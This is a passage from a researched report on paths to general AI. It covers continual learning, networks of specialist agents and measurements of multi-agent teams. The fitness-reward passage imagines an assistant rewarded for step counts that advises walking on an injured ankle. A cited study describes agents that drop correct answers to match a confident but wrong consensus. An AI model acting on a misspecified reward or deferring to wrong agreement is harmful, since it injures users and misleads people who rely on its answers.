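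With this change, the network remained able to learn throughout the sequence of image tasks. Dohare and colleagues also trained a larger network to recognize 5 kinds of object, then 10, and so on up to 100. With ordinary training, it ended up less accurate than a new network trained on all 100 from the start, but continual backpropagation largely prevented this. In a third experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to keep walking while the friction of the ground changed every 2 million steps. A standard reinforcement-learning method did well at first and then deteriorated badly. Continual backpropagation, combined with a small penalty on large weights, kept the robot walking well. The penalty, a simpler and much older technique, also helped on its own in some of the tests.

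These results are convincing evidence about plasticity, but they provide little evidence about forgetting. The researchers tested each pair of objects only while the network was learning it, and in the experiment with 100 kinds of object, the network could keep training on the earlier ones. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. He may be right, but replacing units that seem useless now could also erase a skill that the agent will need later.

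### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, video-game programmer John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026), the lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. A single data-center chip can draw 700 watts. The venture capital firms Sequoia Capital, Radical Ventures and Amplify Partners led an investment in the lab in November. Nichols (2026), in *Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital*, reports that the amount has not been disclosed.

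Oak Lab has published one early result, which The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes. It extends Sutton's 1992 method of using separate learning rates to neural networks. In the lab's own tests, the extended method learned a real pattern in noisy data, while a standard training method also learned much of the noise. The result is progress on one component of OaK but doesn't demonstrate the whole system.

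Oak Lab's algorithms learn from each moment as it happens, without storing or replaying it. This saves memory and energy but removes the usual protection against forgetting. The agent also cannot revisit a rare and informative event, except through whatever its model retained.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has far more money. Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest seed investment in European history, at a valuation of $5 billion. Three of the six new cofounders had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat leading players of the video game StarCraft II. In June, Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that the company had no product.

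The two companies are taking different approaches. Ineffable has arranged to use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips in Google's data centers. Oak Lab's founders think deep learning itself needs fundamentally new ideas, although Silver and Sutton had written a year earlier that existing technology, with suitable algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation. Investors' confidence in Ineffable seems to rest mainly on its founders' achievements in games, which don't show whether the approach will work where nobody can write down the rules.

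### The case for starting from text

Real experience is much slower than simulation. If one attempt at making tea takes ten minutes, a single robot would need about 93 years to make as many attempts as AlphaGo Zero played games in three days. A thousand robots that shared what they learned could finish in about five weeks. Running many copies helps less when results come slowly. For example, a bad clause in a three-year lease may cause no trouble until the tenant moves out. Silver and Sutton acknowledge this limit, citing drug trials, which cannot finish overnight however much computing power is available. They see it as a possible safety benefit, since it might slow AI self-improvement.

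Rewards for open-ended tasks are also hard to specify. Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could combine measurements into a reward that suits each user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might use heart rate, sleep and step count, and the user's satisfaction would help correct the reward. This would need much less human input than having people rate every piece of advice. But an assistant rewarded for steps could recommend walking on an injured ankle, and the user might be satisfied until the injury got worse. Correction works only if people notice the problem in time, and Silver and Sutton admit that it cannot guarantee a perfect match with what people want.

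A system trained on text also starts far ahead of one that learns only from experience. An agent with no knowledge of language that chose at random from 50,000 pieces of words would have about a 1 in 10⁴⁷ chance of producing a particular ten-piece sentence. It might never earn a reward to learn from, whereas a base model can already write a passable lease and improve on it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero needed a base model for this reason, and AlphaStar learned by imitating human players before it trained through self-play.

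In the interview *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel argued to Sutton that language models could be the foundation for learning from experience. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning should be "friends", and he expects people to copy a trained robot's knowledge into new robots instead of teaching each one from the beginning. But he objects that a language model's weights never change while it works, so it cannot build up expertise as a person does.

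However, a model can learn some things without changing its weights, by adapting to feedback in its working context or by keeping notes. Silver and Sutton's own definition of reinforcement learning includes the first method, which is how GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. These methods may be enough to remember where the mugs are, or even to learn a new procedure over an afternoon. They look less promising for skills that people improve through months of practice, such as judging when a tenant's complaint will turn into a dispute, because the agent would have to write down what it had learned and find the right notes each time.

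Updating a text-trained model's weights during use would combine the two approaches, but it would bring back forgetting and lost plasticity in a much larger network than any Dohare and colleagues tested. Sutton's research could therefore help the companies he criticizes, even if nobody ever builds a general agent that learns from scratch.

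## The proposal that general intelligence will appear in networks of agents, 2019 to 2026

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought that no single agent would need the general ability Sutton hopes to build into one. His 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes Comprehensive AI Services. A service is an AI system that does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and has no further aims once it has delivered the result. The services are comprehensive if together they cover every task people want done, including developing new services.

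Most of the generality comes from that last task. A switchboard connected to ten thousand expert programs cannot play a newly invented card game. But if one of the programs can train a new program to play the game and connect it to the switchboard, the system might be able to play the same day. Drexler expected this ability to grow out of the ordinary automation of AI research, in which engineers use AI tools to build better ones, so improvement would not require an agent that rewrites itself.

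Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, proposed a more decentralized network, which he and Gabriel Axel Montes described in 2019. It drew on SingularityNET, an online marketplace where AI services from different developers can find and pay one another. For example, a service that summarizes reports might come across a page in Finnish and pay another service to translate it. Goertzel hoped that general intelligence would emerge from many such exchanges without anyone planning it. However, the summarizer has to detect that it can't read Finnish, and narrow programs often fail to detect when a task is beyond their abilities.

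### Patchwork AGI

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) developed ideas like these into the hypothesis that AGI might first appear as a patchwork, a network of agents that have complementary skills and tools but are not general individually. Their main concern is safety, because developers mostly test one model at a time and could miss an ability that exists only in the network.

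In such a network, an agent passes each task to whichever agent has the most skill or the right tools. If none is good enough, the agents can break the task up, restate it or work on it together. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report:

1. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings.
2. Agent C, which specializes in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
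3. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyze trends.
4. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

They conclude that the network can do financial analysis although none of its members can. But the members differ mainly in their tools, and a capable model with a search engine, a document reader and a code interpreter could do the whole job alone. Agent A also needs more than a narrow skill, because it has to decide what a financial report should contain and which steps will produce one, and ideally it would detect when Agent C had confused millions with billions. If it could do this for reports on any subject, it would already be fairly general.

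The economic argument for patchworks is that the best models cost too much for most work. Suppose a leading model charges $1 for a task and makes a mistake 1% of the time, while a specialist charges 5 cents and makes a mistake 5% of the time. If a mistake costs $5 to fix, the leading model costs $1.05 per task on average and the specialist 30 cents. If a mistake costs $100, the leading model costs $2 and the specialist $5.05. Specialists should therefore do well where mistakes are cheap to fix. Cosmos Institute's *Faster Horses* predicts that agents will negotiate prices, place orders and rate one another's trustworthiness, much as firms do.

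This is a good reason to expect networks of many specialists, but it does not explain why such a network would be general. A market supplies what people often pay for, so there may be no agent for a task that comes up only once.

The agents also need a common way to communicate. Tomašev and colleagues point to the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents from different developers work together. They think the spread of such standards could matter as much as better agents. The network will stay sparse if connecting agents remains expensive, but it could grow very quickly if connecting them becomes nearly free. In that case, a better orchestrator might suddenly make existing agents much more capable as a group.

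### Recognizing a patchwork, and the people in it

A patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival. Tomašev and colleagues would look for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, in enough areas of thought to count as general. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks the best groups of agents can do, how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether agents form stable clusters whose members communicate heavily with one another.

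To apply the main criterion, researchers would have to test each agent alone, with the same tools and computing budget as the whole group. Otherwise, a group of ten might succeed only because it made ten attempts. The criterion also becomes harder to meet as individual agents improve. Tomašev and colleagues supported their hypothesis with evidence that most models could not reliably finish software tasks that take a person three hours, but by Anthropic's figures the limit had reached about 12 hours by March 2026. If a single model becomes able to do everything, AGI will have arrived without a patchwork of agents.

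In *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment*, the DeepMind researcher Kalesha Bullard points out that definitions of AGI usually concern individual agents. She proposes "coalitional skill games" to study what groups can do. These games could help separate a group's ability from its best member's, which the studies of human groups often failed to do.

Some members of a patchwork could be people. Tomašev and colleagues concede that human participation arguably trivializes the idea, since a system that includes a person can easily be general. They would still count a network as AGI "in a weaker sense" if it set the objectives and coordinated the work itself, and used people only for narrow expert or physical tasks. A network that pays someone to photograph a damp wall might qualify, but if it relies on a lawyer to decide what to do about the tenant's complaint, a person is doing the difficult part,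 even if the lawyer is one of a thousand members.

### The social account of intelligence

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that human intelligence is already collective and that networks of agents continue its long history. Language let each generation build on what earlier ones had learned, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any member could. For example, a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy.

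On this view, AI is the next step because language models learn from the record of all this social activity. Evans and colleagues expect the next intelligence explosion to involve billions of people and many more agents, in combinations that keep changing. An agent with a difficult problem could make copies of itself, give each copy part of the problem and combine the results. A copy that got stuck could do the same. They want developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. These institutions would have defined roles, like those of judge and attorney in a courtroom.

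The history supports the claim that organization can make intelligent beings far more capable. It is weaker evidence about narrow AI, because the scribe could also have learned to fish, bargain or raise a child. Evans and colleagues also argue that none of the earlier explosions upgraded individual minds, and cite the finding that primate intelligence increased with social group size. But that finding rests largely on primates in larger groups having relatively larger brains, so individual minds seem to have changed too.

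In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) connect the social account to self-directed learning. They think the bottleneck in AI is shifting from absorbing data to generating it, and that interaction between agents could supply new data. Self-play is a simple example, but a society of agents could in principle create a wider range of problems, such as how to divide a harvest or whom to trust.

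In September 2026, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) repeated the argument, this time explicitly about AGI, in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, written for the DeepMind Institute. Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, reports that the institute launched that month as a forum for Google, DeepMind and outside researchers. Bratton et al. suggest that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more than any one model. Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, quotes their view that an agent "appears singular, but is a multitude" of models, memories and tools, and that collective intelligence will lie largely in the rules and feedback of the surrounding software.

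GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 support part of this, since changing the harness raised its score by more than 30 points. However, that harness mainly preserved one model's train of thought and did not involve a society of models. Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, adds that if the ability lies in the orchestration, a named person should be accountable for the orchestration.

A social view of AI doesn't have to lead to a forecast of superintelligence. In 2025, Evans, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and Cosma Shalizi wrote that large models are cultural and social technologies. Farrell and Shalizi returned to the theme in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, calling it a scandal that the 1990s dream of a technological singularity still shapes debate. They also doubt that AGI would make a truly "post-human bureaucracy" possible.

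### Societies of thought

Evans and colleagues rely heavily on an experiment that two of them helped to conduct. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied the reasoning that models write before they answer. They gave 8,262 problems, mostly in logic, mathematics and science, to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four models without the same training in reasoning. They then used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to look for features of conversation in what the models wrote, such as questions followed by answers, changes of viewpoint, and disagreements like "Wait, that can't be right."

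DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed from the same base model, but R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely to pose questions and answer them, and 21 points more likely to change viewpoint, after adjusting for the greater length of its reasoning. Gemini also identified several distinct "voices" in some of the reasoning, including a skeptical checker and a source of new ideas.

Kim and colleagues tested Gemini's judgment on transcripts of real debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true numbers. It assigned 82% of the text to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. This shows that Gemini can tell real people apart fairly well. But a model's reasoning has no real speakers to check Gemini's answers against, and a judge instructed to find voices might mistake one person's second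 thoughts for several voices.

The causal test used a smaller model, with 8 billion weights, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Kim and colleagues found an internal feature that was active at words like "Oh!" in conversation, and strengthened it while the model worked on 1,024 Countdown puzzles. In each puzzle, the model must combine given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, it can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

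Strengthening the "Oh!" feature raised the share of puzzles solved from 27.1% to 54.8% and made the reasoning more conversational. Strengthening randomly chosen conversational features also helped, but only by about 4 points more than strengthening other random features. Weakening the "Oh!" feature made the reasoning less conversational, but accuracy fell only to 23.8%. It would probably have fallen further if the model depended mainly on internal debate, although weakening one feature may not have removed the debate completely.

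The gain may also have a simpler explanation. With the feature strengthened, the model checked its results nearly six more times per puzzle, and repeated checking and retrying helps in Countdown. A single reasoner can benefit from this too, so the gain doesn't necessarily show that the model works like a group of agents.

In a further experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a base model with 3 billion weights on Countdown, rewarding only correct answers and the required format. Questions and disagreements became more common, though neither was directly rewarded. They also first trained some copies of the model on written dialogues and others on solutions in a single voice. After 40 steps of training by reward, the first group solved about 38% of puzzles and the second 28%. With a different small model, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%.

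This is good evidence that the style of reasoning can affect how quickly a small model learns. It does not establish Evans and colleagues' stronger claim that conversation causally accounts for the advantage of leading reasoning models, because the causal tests used small models and mostly one kind of puzzle. It also provides little evidence about joining narrow agents, because a single network that had learned from human text produced all the voices. If one model can hold the discussion by itself, a network of separate agents may be less necessary.

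### The mathematical case for specialists

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, try to prove that a group of specialists will outperform a single large model. They assume that the world contains *K* distinct kinds of task, and that each is simpler than it looks. A lease may be thousands of words long, for example, but the deposit a tenant gets back might depend on three numbers: the amount paid, the cost of repairs and the rent still owed. They compare one learner that faces the full complexity, *D* dimensions, with specialists that face at most *d* dimensions each. With *N* training examples, the errors are roughly proportional to

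single learner: N^(−1/D)

specialists: K × N^(−1/d)

If *D* is 20 and *d* is 3, the single learner needs about a million (2²⁰) times as many examples to halve its error, while the specialists need eight (2³) times as many.

Most of this advantage comes from an unequal comparison. The specialists receive problems already reduced to a few relevant numbers, while the single learner has to cover every possible combination of inputs, including those that never occur. But a single model also trains on real leases and chess positions, which vary in only a few ways. Even a crude method that copies the answer from the most similar past case would benefit. If both sides could use this structure, the single learner's exponent would also be close to −1/*d*, and the enormous gap would disappear.

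Liao and colleagues argue separately that a single model has to compromise between conflicting tasks. If chess works best when some weight is 2 and lease review works best when it is 6, a model that treats the tasks equally might settle on 4, which is wrong for both. But a large network has many weights and can respond differently to a chessboard and a lease. The compromise may therefore be unnecessary if capacity is unlimited, as Liao and colleagues assume when they compare the errors above. They also leave out the benefits of sharing one model across tasks, such as the transfer that Cheng and colleagues found between mathematics, code and science.

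A router also has to send each task to the right specialist. In the proof, the router is a classifier that chooses one of *K* specialists. If it is a neural network with *n* training examples, the bound on its error rate grows in proportion to √(K/n). Going from 100 specialists to 400 therefore doubles the bound, unless the router gets four times as many examples. Choosing the wrong specialist also does more harm when the specialists have less in common. Liao and colleagues conclude that there is a best number of specialists, beyond which routing errors outweigh the benefits of specialization.

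When given a new kind of task, the router has to choose one of the existing specialists even if none is suitable, so it might send a custody dispute to the lease reviewer. Adding a "none of these" option would help it flag such tasks, but the system would still have no specialist for them. The bounds also apply only when new tasks come from the same mix as the training tasks. The proof therefore covers performance on familiar kinds of task, whereas Chollet's definition of intelligence, which Liao and colleagues quote, is about learning unfamiliar ones.

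They extend the argument to agents that work in sequence or combine several results. If three agents in a row each double any error they receive, a small mistake becomes eight times as large. Adding a checker that halves errors reduces this to four times. This is useful design advice, and they blame many failures of existing agent teams on arrangements that let errors spread. But their general result assumes a well-designed arrangement, which is often the hardest thing to achieve.

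Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a single model can also contain specialists. In a mixture-of-experts model, a learned router sends each piece of text to a few of the many smaller networks inside the model. The researchers regard the success of such models as support for their theory, but it also weakens the contrast between one model and many, because developers can get some of the benefits of specialization without building a network of agents.

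### When every member is already general

*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues, describes a similar network, but one made up of AGI agents and with superintelligence as the goal. The agents could organize as a company or through a market. Because agents can exchange information very quickly, an artificial chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee, and the company would need fewer layers of management.

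Genewein and colleagues think human organizations gain mainly from parallel work and diversity. Parallel work gets a job finished sooner and allows more attempts, but patchwork AGI depends on diversity. They observe that specialization in today's AI groups is "often superficial". The members are often the same general model with different instructions, and much of the gain comes from working in parallel. Whether a group of identical models can gain much from specialization is still unknown.

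If a group of agents can free up capacity, it could use that capacity to add agents and specialize further, so the gains might build on one another. Genewein and colleagues call this cooperative self-improvement and leave open whether it will matter much for AI. As with Good's machines, growth would level off if each gain were much smaller than the one before.

### Tasks that nobody foresaw

The main objection to building general intelligence from narrow agents is that no such agent exists for a task nobody foresaw. For example, if the tenants of a building invented a new way to share heating costs and asked a network of narrow agents to run it, the agent that handles leases might apply the usual rules and send everyone the wrong bill.

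Tomašev and colleagues propose that the network break the task into familiar parts. One agent could read the meters, another do the arithmetic and a third write to the tenants. With 100 services, there are a million possible sequences of three, so a network can do far more kinds of task than it has members. But an orchestrator still has to choose the right sequence and notice when none will work, so it faces the same difficulty as Minsky's managers.

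Drexler's answer, to make a new member, deals with the objection more directly and already looks practical for some tasks. A service could turn the rules of a new card game into a program and train a player through self-play. For the heating scheme, the service would have to find out what the tenants consider fair and judge whether the new agent was treating them that way. If it could do this for almost any task, with little practice, it would be a general learner by Chollet's standard, even if it consisted of several services. The other specialists would make the network cheaper and faster, but it would be general because of the service that makes new ones.

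*Emergence is Overrated*, a paper from March 2026, rejects the standard behind the objection. It argues that human intelligence is itself mostly brittle expertise in particular areas, so an "archipelago" of isolated experts would be genuine general intelligence. A network with enough experts could be more useful than any person. But people can also learn new fields, and a chess champion who is hopeless at law could go to law school. A network that never gained a new expert would match a society of experts only until that society needed a new profession.

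Many designers now avoid the problem by starting with general agents. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) describes personal agents that can already plan, search and use tools, and focuses on how they would find, trust and negotiate with one another. If the tenants gave their heating scheme to such a network, any agent in it could at least read the rules and attempt the bills, but that breadth would come from the models inside the network.

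## What teams of AI agents achieve in measurements, 2023 to 2026

A network of agents is at least as broad as its broadest member, but it may perform no better than that member alone, and it usually costs more to run. Since 2023, researchers have measured what language-model agents gain from working in teams, first on short questions and later on longer tasks that require tools.

### How the teams work

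Suppose a bank wants to know whether a company can repay a loan. It could organize a multi-agent system in four basic ways:

- Independent votes: several agents study the whole question separately, and the most common answer wins.
- Debate: the agents read one another's answers, criticize them and answer again, usually for a few rounds.
- Central coordinator: one agent, the orchestrator, hands out parts of the job, checks what comes back and writes the conclusion.
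- Peer exchange: the agents send their findings directly to one another and settle on an answer together.

Early results suggested that adding agents would help on almost any task. "More agents is all you need" became a slogan, and developers released frameworks such as MetaGPT, which gave agents the roles and standard procedures of a software company. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports, in its review of earlier work, that scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, rose steadily with team size and reached 89% with five agents.

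Researchers soon raised doubts about agent teams. One group found that debate among agents did not reliably beat asking a single model several times and taking its most common answer. Another listed 14 ways agent teams fail, and a third found that teams' advantage shrank as the underlying models improved.

HumanEval also makes it easy for a team to score well. Each exercise is fully specified, and an agent answers it once, so if one of five agents makes a mistake, the other four can outvote it. By contrast, an agent repairing a large program reads files, makes a change, runs the tests and decides what to do next, and an early mistake affects everything it sees afterwards.

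### Testing teams at equal compute

Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT suspected that many comparisons between teams and single agents had been unfair because the teams had different instructions or more computing power. They gave every arrangement the same tools and instructions and allowed each the same total amount of work, so a single agent got proportionally more turns than each agent in a team of three.

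The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team: independent agents, a coordinator with workers, peers that debated, and a coordinator whose workers could also message one another. A program joined the independent agents' outputs without a vote, so nothing corrected their errors. The study tested each of the five setups with nine models on four benchmarks and eight models on the other two, for a total of 260 configurations. The strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025.

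| Task | One agent | Coordinator and workers | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | about 21% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | about 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 44.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 17.0% |

The best-known figures from this work are relative changes. The coordinator raised the score in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, an improvement of 80.8%, while the score in Minecraft planning fell from 56.8% to 17.0%, a loss of 70%. Peer exchange did best on web research (34.7%) and office tasks (66.4%). Using a team changed performance by an average of −0.3% across all the tasks and all four kinds of team.

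The financial questions were easy to split into separate parts. One agent could read the news about a merger while another read the company's filings and a third assessed its operations. The coordinator then combined the results. A single agent that went through the same sources in turn tended not to examine any of them in enough depth.

In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before. To make a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone to the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A coordinator split this into three jobs: researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting the wall. Only the crafting job was necessary, since looking up a recipe takes an instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The team spent much of its allowance on messages about a three-step task.

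Coordinated teams took more turns than single agents. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task, a coordinated team averaged 27.7, and a team that combined a coordinator with peer messages averaged 44.3. With an average budget of 4,800 tokens (pieces of words), the single agent had about 670 tokens per turn and the combined team had about 110, which left the team little room for thinking.

The budgets may not have matched, though. Kim and colleagues also report that the single agent had about five times as many successes per thousand tokens as the combined team, although their success rates were nearly the same. This would require the team to have used about five times as many tokens. If so, the case against teams on most of these tasks is stronger than it looks, and some of the gain in financial analysis may have come from extra computation.

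### The 45% threshold and the 17-fold errors

Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results and derived the rule of thumb that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. In the model, adding agents has an effect of 0.040 when the single agent's score is average, and this effect falls by 0.236 for each standard deviation above average. It reaches zero at 0.040/0.236 = 0.17 standard deviations above average, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

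The rule held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark for software repair and command-line tasks. But the 0.040 is uncertain enough that it could be zero or negative, which would move the break-even point. The 0.236 also became doubtful after an adjustment for similarity among results from the same benchmark. In the main results, peer exchange helped with office tasks even though single agents already scored 62.9%, and a coordinator hurt on command-line tasks even though single agents scored only 34.4%. It seems safe to say that a team has less to add when one agent already does well, but not that the break-even point is 45%.

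The statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in scores it was not fitted to. A much simpler version, using only the AI model's general ability and the numbers of tools and agents, explains 36%, so the detailed measurements of coordination added very little to the prediction of scores. The full model was better at ranking the arrangements, picking the best one in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 54% for a choice based on the AI model's ability alone. Those cases came from the same six benchmarks, so someone with a new kind of task should not expect 87%.

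The study found that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for agents that communicated with each other and 4.4 times for agents with a coordinator. This factor is an estimate, based on records of the agents' work, of how much extra computation coordination failures caused. The number of failures rose much less. Independent agents failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, which is 1.18 times as many failures. The amplification factor did not predict success once the study's statistical model took the other measurements into account. A coordinator that checks its workers' results probably catches mistakes, but the benefit is far smaller than the ratio of 17.2 to 4.4 suggests.

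Kim and colleagues also tried larger teams, of up to nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its peak with fewer. Across their results, the number of turns grew roughly as

2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

where *n* is the number of agents. The formula predicts 157 turns for ten agents. On a budget of 4,800 tokens, each turn could then be no longer than a couple of sentences. A team with a larger budget would not face this squeeze, so the formula is a limit on dividing a fixed amount of thinking and not on teams as such.

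Tests of how agents with different skills combine would be more useful for judging the idea of a patchwork AGI, but the closest one mixed strong and weak models on web research. With a coordinator, mixed teams scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams of only the strong model. With peer exchange, they scored 2 points higher, mostly because of the stronger member. Strong workers mattered more than a strong coordinator. Even the weakest member was a general language model, so the experiment provides little evidence about combining specialists as narrow as a chess program.

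### One model talking to itself

In June 2026, Li, Gu and colleagues (*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*) put one to eight copies of the same model into a group chat. Each copy had its own personality, beliefs and expertise. One might be a skeptic who specializes in data, for example. The copies took turns speaking for three rounds, each reading everything said so far, and the first copy then wrote the answer.

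Small models, with 7 or 8 billion weights, performed worse in groups. Models with 70 or 72 billion weights often improved at first and then declined as the group grew. Scores fell most on reasoning subjects such as abstract algebra and formal logic, where Llama-3.1-70B scored up to 27 points lower with eight agents than with one.

A bigger group also produces a longer chat, which by itself could confuse a model. Li and colleagues therefore padded the shorter chats with neutral filler until all were the same length. Qwen2.5-72B's score in abstract algebra still rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight. They concluded that coordination, not text length, causes the decline.

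This control is clever, but the sample is small. Each subject had 17 questions, asked three times, so the rise from 61% to 73% is six more correct answers out of 51. The general pattern is more reliable than any particular best size because it appeared in two families of models and several subjects.

When every agent reads all the earlier messages, the amount of reading grows much faster than the number of agents. Over three rounds, two agents produce 6 messages and 15 readings, while eight agents produce 24 messages and 276 readings. Other researchers have avoided this growth by letting each agent see only its neighbors' messages. Li and colleagues cite work by Qian and others in which such networks kept improving, though more and more slowly, as they grew to hundreds of agents or more.

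If all the agents in a team use the same model, the team may not be necessary. Xiaoxiao Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, turned each member of a team into a skill, a written description of a job with instructions for doing it. A single agent then broke down a mathematics problem, solved it and checked the result in one response, instead of three agents each doing one of those jobs.

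With GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, the single agent used 54% fewer tokens than the team and took half as long on average. It scored 92% on grade-school mathematics, against the team's 94%, and 88% on questions that require combining several facts, against 84%. Both scored 100% on programming, but that test checked only whether the code was syntactically valid. The savings are convincing for simple tasks, where a team's extra tokens mostly go to sending the same text back and forth.

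Li argues that this replacement works only when the agents can take turns, see the same history and use the same model. It doesn't work for debates, for picking the best of several independent attempts, or for agents that hold private information. So a real team has to offer parallel work, different knowledge or different models.

The single agent also has to pick the right skill. In tests with libraries of 5 to 200 skills, it chose accurately until the library reached a certain size, and then much less accurately. Similar skills caused much of the trouble, as they would for a person choosing between "review lease" and "check rental contract". The agent did better when it chose a broad category first and then a skill within it. A router choosing among thousands of specialists would have the same problem.

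### What gets lost between agents

An agent working alone has access to its whole history, while agents in a team must condense their information into messages and choose what to share before it is clear what will matter.

Anthropic tested this with the hidden profile, an old experiment from social psychology described in *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026). Four agents have to make a decision together. The evidence they all share points to the wrong option, and only one or a few of them have the facts that point to the right one. For example, four agents choosing a builder might all know that one firm is cheap and can start on Monday, but only one agent knows that the firm has lost its license.

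Teams from most model families chose correctly in only 17 to 36% of runs. A single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time, so the problem was not too hard for the models. The agents in teams discussed what they all knew and gave too little weight to what only one of them knew. Teams of Anthropic's Mythos 5 did much better, at about 85%, and Azhar and Warren note that nobody knows why.

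The experiment is deliberately harsh, since the shared evidence points to the wrong answer, which it does not do in most jobs. But a team of specialists is useful because its members know different things, and the teams in the experiment failed to use that knowledge.

Agreement can also be misleading because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, as with correlated votes. Li and colleagues found that answers became less consistent as groups grew, and then in some cases more consistent again because the group was wrong every time. They also cite a study by Shehata and Li of a "bystander effect", in which agents that had worked out the right answer gave it up to agree with the others, so an observer would see a confident consensus.

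### Steps that have to wait

Even a team that communicates perfectly can't finish a job faster than its slowest chain of dependent steps. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl worked out what this means for parallel computers. If a share *S* of a job has to be done in sequence and the rest divides perfectly among *N* processors, then

speed-up = 1 / (S + (1 − S)/N)

Suppose a job would take one agent 100 hours, and 5 of those hours have to be done in sequence. If the other 95 hours are split evenly, twenty agents need 5 + 95/20 = 9.75 hours, so they are about 10 times as fast as one. A hundred agents need just under 6 hours, which is about 17 times as fast, and ten thousand need 5 hours and 34 seconds, which is 19.96 times as fast. The speed-up can never exceed 20, because the job takes at least 5 hours with any number of agents.

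A person often does the serial part of the work. *Amdahl's law for AI agents* applies the formula to programmers who can start any number of agents but have to review what the agents write. If an agent takes 90 minutes to change a program and the programmer takes 10 minutes to check the change, a tenth of the work is serial, so adding agents can make the programmer at most 10 times as fast.

Real projects rarely divide so neatly into a serial part and a parallel part. Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, simulated projects as networks of steps, in which each step can start only after the steps it depends on are complete. Whenever an agent ran out of ready steps, a coordinator started a new agent on a waiting one. In a simple chain, like the diorite wall, a second agent never has anything to do. If finishing each step allows ten more to start, ten agents can soon work at once.

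Chai judges a run both by the share of steps completed and by the value of the best step reached. A run can do well on the first measure but poorly on the second. In a search for a better way to train a model, for example, a swarm might try every minor variation in a day without reaching the best method, because that takes a long series of improvements, each of which depends on the result of the last.

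Amdahl's law assumes a fixed division of the job into serial and parallel steps, but a good organizer may find a way to do supposedly serial steps at the same time. The law also describes how quickly a team finishes a job that one agent could finish eventually. Research differs from such jobs because nobody knows in advance which line of work will succeed.

### The large runs of 2026

Most of these experiments used small teams, but in September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, as Live Science (2026) reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. A computer checked the proof, so the result itself is not in doubt.

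The credit is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. The answer matters for judging swarms as well as for fairness, because carrying out a known plan, even a difficult one, is much easier to divide among agents than finding the plan.

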